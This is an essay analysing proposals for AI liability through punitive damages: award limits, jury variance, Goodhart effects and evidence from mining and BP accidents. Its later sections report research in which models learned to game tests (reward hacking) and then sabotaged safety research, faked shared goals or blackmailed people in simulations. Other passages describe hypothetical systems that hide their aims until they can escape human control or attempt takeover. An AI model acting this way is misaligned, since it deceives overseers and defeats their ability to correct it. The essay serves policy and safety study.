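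Whether damages can cover the risk therefore depends heavily on how much money is available to pay them. In his 2025 example, Weil used a limit of $1 trillion because it was a round number, and said the true limit was probably lower. If the limit is $10 billion, which he understood to be the size of the largest insurance policies, a $10 trillion catastrophe would be 1,000 times the limit. If the chance of that catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the warning shot would have to be certain for damages to cover the expected harm.

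Weil added that the condition has to hold for catastrophes of every size. Even that isn't enough if the damages for a single incident have to include the charge for all of them. For example, a system might have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion one. With a $1 trillion limit and a 1% chance of a warning shot, each catastrophe meets the condition on its own. But each adds $10 billion to *N*, so the full award is $2 trillion, and the developer can pay only half.

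More frequent incidents help only up to a point, because *q* can't exceed 100%. If *N* is greater than *A*, the developer can't pay the full charge even when an incident is certain. Ten incidents wouldn't change this unless the developer had time to earn more money between them.

### Juries that are right only on average

Weil is not very worried about inaccurate juries. He said on AXRP that noisy awards would still create the right expectations as long as juries weren't systematically biased. That is true if the developer can pay every award, but if it can't pay the largest ones, it will pay too little on average even when the awards are unbiased.

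Suppose the chance of an incident is 25%, so the correct award in the clinical trial is $8 billion, which is below the $10 billion limit. Half of juries believe the defendant's experts and award $2 billion, while the other half believe the plaintiffs' experts and award $14 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer can pay only $10 billion of the larger one. It therefore pays an average of $6 billion per incident, and its expected payment is $1.5 billion instead of $2 billion. The errors no longer cancel because the limit reduces only the overestimates.

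When incidents are rare, a single jury has to decide the whole amount. Filan suggested that ten cases would be much better than one because they would average out differences between juries, and Weil agreed. If ten incidents were certain and each carried a tenth of *N*, a jury that doubled that amount would award only $400 million.

In *A financial economic theory of punitive damages*, Rhee argues that the core problem with punitive damages is their variance. Rare, very large awards are unpredictable and cause financial distress, which is costly to society. He faults the standard theory for considering only the liability that defendants escape. An award of *N* / *q* is largest when incidents are rarest, so it makes the variance problem worse. It may also deter more than its expected cost would suggest, because executives who would lose their jobs and shares may take a 1% chance of bankruptcy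 more seriously than a $100 million expense. But once the award is large enough to bankrupt the company, they have no financial reason to care how much larger it is.

### The price of extinction

At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an uninsurable risk of $80 billion, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance is a risk of $8 trillion.

Even if an incident is certain to happen, the smaller sum is eight times the largest insurance policies Weil knew of. If the chance of an incident is 10%, the award for the one-in-a-million risk is $800 billion.

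If a developer can pay $10 billion, the scheme can charge in full for an extinction risk of at most one in eight million. If it can pay $1 trillion, the limit is one in 80,000. Both limits assume that an incident is certain, and they shrink in proportion to its probability if it isn't. For the developer with $10 billion, Weil's ratio would have to be at least eight million warning shots for every extinction.

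Weil accepts that some risks are too high for his scheme. On AXRP, he said that if a system had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the award would be too big to collect. He added that in other cases a reasonable person would certainly have put the risk at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or one in a million. If the catastrophe is extinction, the charges for those risks are $800 trillion, $80 trillion and $80 billion. No company could pay the first two. In the 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he gave a 5% chance of extinction as an example of a risk that couldn't be charged for even indirectly. That is 4,000 times the one-in-80,000 limit.

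The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact value placed on a life. Regulators use $10 million per life for small risks to a few people, and one could object that multiplying this by the whole population gives a sum larger than everything humans own. But even at $100,000 per life, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of extinction comes to $80 billion.

An award too large to pay can still discourage a developer from deploying a system at all, because the company could lose everything it has. Weil described a developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected profit is $50 billion and the expected harm is $80 billion. If it had $100 billion to lose, it would hold back only if it thought a judgment against it was more likely than not. If it deployed the system anyway, punitive damages would give it no reason to reduce a 1-in-100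 chance of extinction to 1 in 10,000, because the award for either risk would take everything the company has.

For such cases, Weil would let a regulator ask a court to forbid a system's training or deployment, or to impose conditions on it. He thought this would be politically very difficult.

### When the catastrophe comes first

Lawsuits take years, and *q* includes only those that end in a judgment before any catastrophe. Suppose the clinical trial has a 20% chance of injuring its patients, and the correct award is therefore $10 billion, which is all the developer has. If there is also a 10% chance that some AI catastrophe closes the courts while the case is pending, *q* falls to 18% and the correct award rises to $11.1 billion, more than the developer can pay.

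Delay weakens the threat of damages even if the courts survive. For a company that discounts future costs at 10% a year, paying $10 billion in five years is equivalent to paying about $6.2 billion today. A court could add interest, but a developer that already owed as much as it could pay couldn't cover it. A developer that grew quickly before payment was due could pay more, so delay does not always reduce what victims collect.

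The worst case is a system whose danger grows quickly. Its *N* is high, and its *q* is low because there is little time for a small incident and a lawsuit before a catastrophe. The correct award is then enormous, but the developer expects to pay little.

Weil replies that the scheme doesn't depend on anyone paying damages. On AXRP, he said that if the rule were already in place, a developer might try so hard to avoid punitive damages that no case ever arose. The developer would only need to think a case was likely.

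Setting out the rule in a statute is a good way to deal with one problem of timing. Courts make rules by deciding cases and can't announce them in advance, and Weil told The Cognitive Revolution that developers might make the most important decisions before the first cases are over. With a statute, a developer would take the rule into account before deploying its first dangerous system. It would have to predict how juries would apply the statute without any past awards to go by, but it would know that the charge existed.

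However, the reply doesn't address the collectable limit. When the full award is more than a developer could pay, its expected payment is the chance of a judgment multiplied by the amount it could pay, or *qA*. A statute can't increase the developer's assets or make a warning shot more likely to come before the catastrophe. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that developers would have too little incentive to reduce uninsurable risks that were unlikely to produce warning shots.

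If no case arises because the developer has made its system safer in general, the threat of damages has worked and nobody needs to pay. But the developer may instead have removed only the failures that would lead to lawsuits. Weil told AXRP that he was worried about this and called it a Goodhart problem, after the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The limit on what can be collected makes the problem worse, because a developer that can't pay the full award saves money by preventing small incidents whether or not it also prevents the catastrophe.

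## What it means for a small harm to be correlated with a catastrophe

Weil would award punitive damages only for compensable harms that are "correlated" with an uninsurable risk. The word could mean two things, and the scheme works under only one of them. It could mean that both harms tend to occur in the same systems, so that an AI system that deceives patients is more likely than most to be capable of killing a million people. It could also mean that the same precaution reduces both.

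Flickering lights and fires, for example, both tend to occur in old houses with bad wiring. If a city fined landlords for every flicker, a landlord could prevent both by replacing the wiring, or just fit bulbs that don't flicker. The bulbs are much cheaper and would end the fines, but they wouldn't make a fire any less likely. Flickering lights are a good way to find dangerous houses, but fining landlords for them prevents fires only if the landlords respond by fixing the wiring.

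Weil treats a small harm as correlated with a catastrophe when the same precaution reduces the risk of both. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* proposes the damages for cases where a company's efforts to avoid the small harm "would, by default, tend to mitigate the uninsurable risks". The words "by default" matter because a company will usually choose the cheapest precaution that works against the small harm.

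*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, argues that if catastrophic but survivable risks are correlated with existential ones, reducing the survivable risks should also reduce the existential ones. This follows if "correlated" means that the same precautions reduce both, but not if it means only that both occur in the same systems.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this mistake "causal Goodhart" in their classification of Goodhart's law failures, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. It occurs when a measure and a goal go together but changing one may not change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a chatbot whose longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good. But if the training rewards length, the chatbot will produce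 longer answers that are no better.

The same precaution can also reduce two harms that never occur in the same system. Suppose a training run has a 20% chance of producing a clumsy system, which coerces patients and gets caught, and a 0.2% chance of producing a cunning one, which behaves perfectly until it can cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. The developer can't know in advance which it will get, but better training makes both less likely. If the developer must pay $10 billion for the clumsy system, its expected payment at the start of training is $2 billion, which equals the expected harm from the cunning one. The charge can therefore work even if the system that hurt the patients could never have caused a catastrophe itself.

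### A filter or a delay

The charge's effect can depend greatly on which precaution the developer takes. Suppose again that the clinical trial has a 20% chance of an incident (*q*) and an uninsurable risk (*N*) of $2 billion. The correct award is *N* / *q*, or $10 billion, and the law makes this a fixed charge for every incident of this kind. The developer expects to pay $2 billion, which is the right amount as long as it takes no further precautions.

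The developer could add an output filter that blocks coercive messages before the patients see them. The filter would halve the chance of an incident, but the system would have the same goals, so the uninsurable risk would fall by only 2%. The developer could instead delay the release and train the system better, which would cut both the chance of an incident and the uninsurable risk by 30%. The elasticity is 0.04 for the filter (2% divided by 50%) and 1 for the delay.

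Under the fixed charge, the filter lowers the chance of paying $10 billion from 20% to 10%, which saves the developer $1 billion. The delay lowers it to 14%, which saves $600 million. But the filter removes $40 million of uninsurable risk, while the delay removes $600 million.

A court could correct this by recalculating the award from the developer's actual *N* and *q*. The developer's expected payment would then equal *N*, so each precaution would reduce the payment by exactly as much as it reduced the risk. Alternatively, a court might get *N* right but leave the multiplier at 5 because it can't tell how the filter changed the chance of an incident. The developer would then face a 10% chance of paying $9.8 billion if it bought the filter, or a 14% chance of paying $7 billion if it delayed. The expected payment is $980 million in both cases, so the developer would save the same amount whichever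 it chose.

| How the court sets the award | Saved by the filter | Saved by the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $10 billion | $1 billion | $600 million |
| 5 × actual *N* | $1.02 billion | $1.02 billion |
| Actual *N* / actual *q* | $40 million | $600 million |
| Fall in uninsurable risk, for comparison | $40 million | $600 million |

A developer could take both precautions, but under the fixed charge the filter makes the delay less attractive. Suppose the delay costs $400 million. On its own, it saves the developer $600 million, so it is worth doing. Once the filter is in place, the expected payment is only $1 billion, and a delay that cuts it by 30% saves just $300 million. The developer then releases the system on time, and society loses because the delay would have removed $588 million of the remaining risk, more than its $400 million cost.

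Recalculating the award helps only if the developer can pay it. With the filter in place, the accurate award is $19.6 billion, but if the developer can pay only $10 billion, the filter again saves it $1 billion.

If courts could measure each developer's uninsurable risk exactly and collect the full award, elasticity would hardly matter, and almost any injury could serve as the occasion to collect. The cruder the award, the more elasticity matters. Under a fixed charge, the charge's effect depends entirely on elasticity, because the developer's payment falls only when incidents become rarer.

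### When fewer incidents mean more danger

A precaution can also have a negative elasticity, meaning it prevents small harms but makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose the developer penalises the system during training whenever a monitor catches it deceiving patients, and the system learns to deceive them more skilfully. Incidents fall by half, but the uninsurable risk rises by 10%. Under the fixed charge, the developer would save $1 billion by making a change that adds $200 million of risk.

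El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They proved that the outcome depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, especially on how often that gap is extremely large. Very large gaps make harm more likely. Such gaps could easily exist between a developer's incident record and the uninsurable risk from its systems. Most systems with a spotless record may be safe, but a few may be cunning and pose an enormous risk.

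This limits what one can learn from past incidents. Even if systems that cause small harms have so far been the more dangerous ones, that pattern could disappear once developers have billions of dollars to gain from a clean record. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats it as only a first test to check whether the correlation continues while people push the measure as far as they can. The correlation may vanish even though the goal keeps improving, so it is better to look at the goal itself. Here, that means checking whether the precautions developers adopt under the charge make a catastrophe less likely.

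### When the charge would work

Damages for a small harm are more likely to reduce the risk of a catastrophe under five conditions. The two harms should have a shared cause, such as goals that the system picked up in training. The small harm should be likely to happen first. The cheapest way to prevent it should act on the shared cause. If faulty wiring makes a house's lights flicker, for example, rewiring the house also reduces the risk of a fire, but replacing the bulbs doesn't. The victims should be able to tell which system hurt them, and the developer should have little opportunity to hide the incident.

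In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of his January 2024 paper, Weil expects that victims will often be able to trace an AI harm to a specific system and the company behind it. The other conditions hold much better for some kinds of threat than for others.

### Clumsy systems and cunning ones

The scheme works best for a misaligned system that is too weak or short-sighted to avoid getting caught, as in the clinical trial example. On AXRP, Weil also described a failed takeover attempt in which a system scams people online to build up resources, and perhaps takes over the server it runs on, before somebody shuts it down. The people it scammed could then sue for damages.

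A system might try this before it was strong enough to succeed. Weil pointed to Joe Carlsmith's work on the choices such a system would face. Further training may change its goals if it waits, so it may do better to act now and accept some chance of failure. Weil thought that some of these failed attempts might have had a real chance of succeeding, in which case the world would have been lucky.

The shared cause is clear in these cases, and the small harm could well come first. It's less clear that the cheapest precaution would address that cause. Weil expects the developer to withdraw the system and retrain it after a failure, but before any failure an output filter may be cheaper. Some small harms may also go unreported or never be traced to the developer. Patients in a clinical trial know who ran it, and doctors record what happened to them, but scam victims may not even know that an AI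 system was involved. A developer that finds a rogue copy on its own servers could delete it and tell nobody.

A developer could also defend itself by pointing to the system's weakness and short-sightedness. Weil accepts that a developer that had been very confident that the system's goals were narrow might not have risked anything very bad, but he doubts that developers could usually show they had been that confident. A developer that merely got lucky would still owe the full charge, because the risk is judged at the time of training or deployment.

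It is much harder to charge a developer for the catastrophic risk posed by a cunning system. In Noema, Weil described one that serves its users faithfully until it can escape human control. It injures nobody before then, so nobody has grounds to sue. When Filan suggested that very capable systems might either cause no harm or succeed in causing a catastrophe, Weil answered that even if one system had no near misses, a very similar one might. A developer makes many choices when building a system and can't be sure which of them would lead to a near miss.

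This is a reasonable answer while training is more likely to produce clumsy systems than cunning ones. In the earlier example, the clumsy kind was 100 times as likely, and the award was $10 billion. But as systems become more capable, they may get better at judging when they could succeed. If each kind had a 1% chance of arising, the uninsurable risk would be $10 billion and the correct award would be $1 trillion. No developer could pay that, so the charge would fail when the danger was greatest.

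Weil concedes that this is a weakness. He told AXRP that he didn't know how likely harms of different sizes were, or whether some kinds of failure had no near misses. In the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he added that the scheme would not work very well if the people making the key decisions expected warning shots to be rare. A developer that expects no warning shots from its systems is therefore equally hard to deter whether or not it is right. Weil was also unsure whether any politically realistic policy would do much about risks without warning shots. In Noema he suggested, as a possible backstop, that a regulator approve AI systems as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

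### Weapons

The danger has a different cause when a person uses an AI system to build a weapon that could kill huge numbers of people. The system may do exactly what its user wants, and the danger depends on how much knowledge the system contains and how well its safeguards work. A filter that blocks answers about dangerous viruses acts directly on that cause, so the same kind of precaution that did so little in the clinical trial could have a high elasticity here.

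But the elasticity depends on which small harm the court charges for. Suppose a criminal gets around a model's safeguards and uses the model to run an internet scam. If the same trick would have worked for a biological weapon, a general fix would prevent both. But the developer could instead block only scams, which would leave the weapons risk unchanged. A small poisoning carried out with the model's help would be a much better basis for the charge, because the precautions against it are closer to those against a mass killing.

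Such incidents may be rare, and many of them would not lead to a lawsuit. If the police arrest a man who has half-built a weapon, he has not hurt anyone, so nobody has a claim for damages. An attacker might also succeed at the first serious attempt. If he does hurt only a few people, he has good reason to hide which model he used, and hiding it is easier if he ran it on his own computer. Weil thinks the developer of an open-weights model (one that anyone can download and modify) could plausibly be liable for harm done with a modified version, but the victims would still have to find out which model was used.

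*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), a paper on whether such models could help people obtain pandemic viruses, proposes a form of liability that doesn't require a near miss. Lawmakers would make developers liable for catastrophes that result from releasing a model's weights and require them to carry insurance. Outside experts would test the model, and the premium would depend on how dangerous it appeared. The developer would pay the premium before anyone was hurt, so it wouldn't matter whether small attacks came first or whether their victims could trace them to the model.

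### Racing

Weil's scheme does least about the danger that companies create by rushing each other. In Noema, he gave the example of a developer that publishes information about an advanced system, as Meta plausibly did when it released its Llama 3.1 model. This helps other companies catch up, and the leading developers may respond by rushing out new products. People hurt by one of those products can sue the company that made it, but they can't plausibly sue the company that started the rush, even though it made the harm more likely. In *The limits of liability*, Weil says it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold that company responsible for the harm.

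The charge would still make hurrying more expensive. Suppose that four rivals respond to the release by skipping the $200 million round of testing that would have halved their uninsurable risk from $2 billion to $1 billion each. Each rival would owe an extra $1 billion in expected damages, so it would skip the testing only if it valued being early at more than $800 million. Being early might be worth that much in a race where the winner takes most of the market. The total risk would then rise by $4 billion, and the company that set off the race would pay none of it.

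If one company's announcement leads another to rush out a product that injures someone, the injury is evidence about the product and its maker, but the victim has no practical way to connect it to the announcement. No small harm could therefore serve as a basis for charging the company that made the announcement. For this reason, Weil accepts that liability can't fully correct for racing.

### Rewarding what can be measured

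Even when small harms share a cause with catastrophes, a developer may find it easier to improve its record of small harms than to make its system safer. Economists call this the multitask problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when a worker has several tasks and an employer can measure only some of them.

Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher can spend time on the basic skills in the test, or on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test doesn't measure. A bonus for scores makes the teacher work harder on basic skills, but perhaps at the expense of everything else. In the simplest case, where test scores measure the teacher's effort perfectly, the best bonus for each unit of effort on basic skills is

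*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and *B*₂ is the same for the other skills. The *C* terms describe how much of a burden the work is for the teacher. The ratio *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂ is the amount of effort the teacher takes away from the other skills for each extra unit spent on basic skills. The bonus should be smaller than *B*₁ if the ratio is positive, because the tasks compete, and larger if it is negative, because work on one makes the other easier.

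For an AI developer, the measured task is preventing small injuries and the unmeasured one is preventing catastrophe. Suppose an hour spent preventing catastrophe is worth 200 times as much as an hour spent preventing injuries. If each hour on injuries takes a hundredth of an hour away from catastrophe, the best incentive is 1 − 200 × 0.01, or −1. Taken literally, a negative incentive means rewarding developers for injuring people. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a worker can always do worse on purpose, so in practice the best incentive would be zero. If each hour on injuries instead added a hundredth of an hour on catastrophe, the best incentive would be 3. Because catastrophe matters so much more, charging for injuries can do harm even if the two kinds of work compete only slightly.

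Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that an employer should sometimes pay a fixed wage with no bonus. They imagine a building contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose attention to detail is not. If the work is worthless without attention to detail, any bonus for punctuality makes things worse, because the contractor will put all his effort into finishing on time.

This result depends on the contractor doing some careful work without a bonus. For AI, it would matter only if developers already worked voluntarily to reduce catastrophic risk, since a charge for small harms can't divert a developer from work it isn't doing. A company can also hire more people, whereas a teacher has limited hours. The multitask problem is therefore most serious for a developer that already has a good safety team, because the charge might shift that team from preventing catastrophes to preventing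 whatever harms lead to lawsuits.

### Hiding incidents and settling quietly

A worker can also improve the measure without doing either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test. An AI developer could similarly hide incidents. Under the fixed charge of $10 billion, hiding half of them would save the developer $1 billion, as much as the filter would, without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

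A developer could get the same saving from good lawyers. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that Weil's damages would send developers a very indirect and noisy signal about what to fix, and that they might find a powerful legal team a safer investment than better safety. He also warns that small harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Trout was arguing for his own alternative, in which the government charges developers a fee, but his point about lawyers is strong, because a developer would pay up to $1 billion for anything that halved its chance of losing in court.

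Settlements are harder to judge. In the clinical trial, a $10 billion award would give each of the 100 patients $100 million. If the developer offered each of them $1 million, ten times what the injury cost them, many might accept. If all did, the developer would pay $100 million, or 1% of the correct charge, and a confidentiality clause could keep other victims and the public from learning of the incident.

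But the prospect of costly settlements, as well as judgments, can also push companies towards safer practices, as an article in Lawfare points out. If the patients' lawyers knew that a jury might award each patient $100 million, and thought they had an even chance of winning, they would hold out for close to $50 million per patient. The developer would pay far too little only if the patients didn't know how dangerous the system was. Quiet settlements are therefore a problem mainly when the developer has also hidden what went wrong.

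### Giving elasticity more weight

To counter this kind of gaming, Weil proposes scaling the award by the elasticity of the most cost-effective precautions. A developer would then gain little from eliminating small harms that have little to do with catastrophe.

In the clinical trial, if the filter is the most cost-effective way to prevent the injuries, the relevant elasticity is 0.04. The court would multiply the $10 billion charge by 0.04 and award $400 million. The developer's expected payment would be 20% of that, or $80 million. The filter would halve this payment, saving the developer $40 million, which equals the uninsurable risk the filter removes. The developer would therefore no longer spend up to $1 billion on the filter, and hiding half of the incidents would also save it only $40 million.

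However, the delay would now save the developer only 30% of $80 million, or $24 million, even though it removes $600 million of risk, so the developer would release the system on time. If the court used the delay's elasticity of 1 instead, the award would go back to $10 billion and the filter would again save $1 billion. Elasticity depends on the precaution as well as the injury, so a single figure can't give the right reward for both the filter and the delay. Weighting the award by elasticity stops the developer from wasting money on its record, but to get the developer to choose the delay, the court still has to estimate how each precaution changes the uninsurable risk.

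## Evidence from industrial accidents and AI experiments

Nobody has measured how much precautions change the chance of an AI catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened. The nearest evidence comes from workplaces and from AI experiments. Safety experts have argued since the 1930s about whether preventing minor injuries at work also prevents deaths, and AI researchers have trained small faults into models to see what else goes wrong. Both kinds of evidence use a lesser harm as a stand-in for catastrophe. None of the studies calculates an elasticity (the percentage fall in the large risk for each one percent fall in the small harm), so the elasticities and dollar figures below are rough illustrations based on their results.

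### Heinrich's triangle

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich drew on about 50,000 workplace incidents to conclude that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents in which nobody was hurt. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, separate two claims in the theory that grew out of his work: that the numbers follow a regular ratio, and that small and large accidents have similar causes.

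The two claims matter to different parts of Weil's scheme. The ratio describes how many warning shots come before a catastrophe, which helps determine whether a developer can pay the award. Elasticity depends on whether the small and large harms share causes. Heinrich's ratio could be exactly right even if the measures that prevented the 300 harmless incidents did nothing to prevent the major injury.

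Critics have disputed both claims. As Yorio and Moore recount, Rebbitt pointed out that Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio, and Taxis and colleagues found no fixed ratio in healthcare. Manuele argued that deaths and severe injuries often happen without warning from lesser incidents. The evidence on causes is mixed. Saloniemi and Oksanen found that accidents of different severity had different causes, but Wright and van der Schaaf found that the causes were much the same on British railways.

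Yorio and Moore tested the theory on records from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012, asking whether a mine with more incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. The table shows the factor by which the odds of a death rose with each extra incident the year before, first for each type of incident alone and then after controlling for the other types and for employees' hours.

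| Incident in the previous year | Alone | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted working days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable incident with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the link disappears with the controls. A mine where people work more hours has more injuries and also more deaths.

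Mines that had a death averaged 5.48 lost-time injuries in the year before. If the link between injuries and deaths were causal, halving those injuries would cut the odds of a death by about 23% using the first column, an elasticity of roughly 0.5. Using the second column, it would cut the odds by about 3%, an elasticity of roughly 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The true effect may lie in between, because Yorio and Moore warn that controlling for a mine's size can also hide real effects.

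They expect that reducing lesser incidents would reduce deaths, but by "an unknown proportion", and Weil's formula requires that proportion. Their study followed mines over time without changing anything in them, so it can't show what a particular precaution would have achieved. They also did not investigate whether the deaths and the lesser incidents had the same causes.

### Injury rates at BP's refineries

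On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP set up an independent panel, chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, to investigate safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) is usually known as the Baker Panel.

The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers accidents such as falls, which usually hurt one worker at a time, while process safety means keeping dangerous materials from leaking, burning or exploding. Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal* that the panel found BP had significantly improved personal safety but had wrongly taken its falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

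A precaution such as a better handrail prevents falls but not explosions, so its elasticity is close to zero. If a regulator had charged BP for the risk of an explosion by fining it for ordinary injuries, the fines would have shrunk as BP's injury record improved, whether or not its refineries were becoming less likely to explode. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) called on BP to adopt new indicators of safety performance.

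The finding by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel shows that a large company with strong reasons to avoid an explosion could misread its own safety record. The panel reviewed one company after a disaster, so its finding doesn't prove that injury rates are always a poor guide to the risk of explosions. The panel also warned that a long period without a process accident doesn't necessarily mean that all is well, and may make people complacent.

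### Accidents with the same hazard

Small accidents seem to be a better guide to large ones when both involve the same hazard. Bellamy (2015), in *Safety Science*, concluded that analysing ordinary workplace accidents can help prevent major ones, provided the comparison stays within one type of hazard. By that test, a refinery can learn something about explosions from a small gas leak but not from a sprained ankle.

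The mining data offer some support. With the controls, incidents that hurt nobody still predicted deaths, but lost-time injuries did not. About 75% of the harmless incidents were unplanned falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face, which Yorio and Moore note could easily have killed someone. They speculate that such incidents share more of their causes with deaths than lost-time injuries do.

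The effect is still small. Mines that had a death averaged 1.76 harmless incidents the year before, and halving that number would cut the odds of a death by only about 2%. However, this figure covers deaths of every kind and doesn't measure the effect of any particular precaution. Better roof support would prevent both harmless and deadly rockfalls, so its elasticity for rockfall deaths could be close to 1.

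This supports Weil's requirement that the small harm be related to the catastrophe, but it leaves open what counts as the same hazard for an AI system. Refinery engineers know that falls and explosions have different physical causes. Nobody has a comparable understanding of why an AI model misbehaves, and the experiments suggest that faults that look unrelated can share a cause.

### A narrow fault that spreads

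Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing AI model to a particular job. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). "Emergent misalignment" is now the usual name for broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow training.

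About 20% of the model's answers to a set of eight questions were misaligned, but this figure probably overstates the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team chose those eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting, and that the rate of misaligned answers was only 6% on the 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

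The result suggests that two very different harms can share a cause, as Weil's scheme requires. A developer that kept the flawed code out of its training data would prevent both the security flaws and the broader misbehaviour. But *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the broader misbehaviour did not appear in control models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The models trained on the teaching version learned to write the same flawed code without becoming broadly misaligned on the standard questions. A developer may therefore be able to prevent the broader misbehaviour without fixing the security flaws.

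Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training early can also prevent broad misalignment while keeping most of the flawed coding skill. They reproduced the original result on GPT-4o, and they trained 12 open models twice each, testing them with 240 prompts. Only two of the 12 became broadly misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Three others did so once. In these seven training runs, broad misalignment appeared after the model had learned most of the flawed coding. In five of them, stopping before it became significant kept at least 90% of the flawed coding skill. The average for all seven was 93%.

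Stopping early would thus cut the small fault by about 7% and the broad one almost completely, for an elasticity of around 14. Under a fixed charge, an elasticity this high gives the developer too little credit for the precaution. Suppose that insecure code is the compensable harm and the figures are the same as in the clinical trial, where a 20% chance of a $10 billion award reflects $2 billion of uninsurable risk. If stopping early reduced incidents by 7%, the developer would save only $140 million, even if it had removed nearly all of the $2 billion. With a fixed charge, the developer's saving equals the fall in risk only when the elasticity is 1. The saving is too large when the elasticity is lower and too small when it is higher.

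As with rockfalls, the link between small and large failures was tighter when they were similar in kind. Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned on the researchers' general test, and stopping training early never prevented this while keeping 90% of what the model had learned. This is partly because the test included questions about safety and harm, which were close to what the training had taught.

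In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow task and found no strong case in which a model learned the task equally well but behaved better in general. Their results may differ from Schreiber and Goldstein's partly because they judged learning by how closely the model fitted its training data, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein tested how well it could write flawed code.

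The effect may also depend on details that no developer would think to check. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it was much more brittle than earlier work implied, and very sensitive to minor features of the training data. Differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples had seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. An elasticity measured in one experiment might therefore not apply to a slightly different training run, let alone to another company's model.

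### When a model learns to cheat

Betley's team deliberately put the fault into its model, which a developer would not normally do, but a fault such as reward hacking can arise by itself. Developers often train a model by rewarding it for results, such as code that passes a set of tests, and the model may find a way to get the reward without doing the work.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic describe training a model on coding tasks that Anthropic used for its real products, after giving it some help in finding the loopholes. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its trainers' goals.

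Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that it could pass by cheating, and scored it on ten measures of misbehaviour, including two simulated workplaces where it could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Misbehaviour rose at about the same time as the model learned to cheat, with no such rise in the runs where it didn't learn to. The study covers only one model and one set of tasks, with four or five training runs for each condition.

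Two other attempts produced weaker results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute found that four open models cheated consistently but showed low rates of broader misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that cheating didn't lead to the worst kinds of misbehaviour when researchers used only reward-based training.

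If cheating spreads in some models but not in others, a ban on cheating would have a different elasticity in each. Where it doesn't spread, preventing it would still help customers who want working code but wouldn't reduce the larger danger.

### What the remedies did

Anthropic's team tried several remedies. The most obvious was to prevent the model from cheating. Another, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, without trying to prevent it. The theory is that a model has learned from its original training data to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission breaks the association. The team also tried ordinary safety training, in which the model practised behaving well in conversations that resembled chats with users.

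The table combines their results, as Dubiński and colleagues report them, with those of Jose and Stastny. In the last column, broad misbehaviour stands in for uninsurable risk.

| Remedy | Small failure | Broader misbehaviour | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the loopholes | Cheating stops | No rise (Jose and Stastny) | About 1 |
| Inoculation prompting | Cheating continues | Down 75–90% (Anthropic); close to that of models that never cheated (Jose and Stastny) | Undefined, because the small failure doesn't fall |
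| Safety training in chats | Misbehaviour in chats falls to zero | Up to 70% remains on some agentic tests (Anthropic) | As low as 0.3 |

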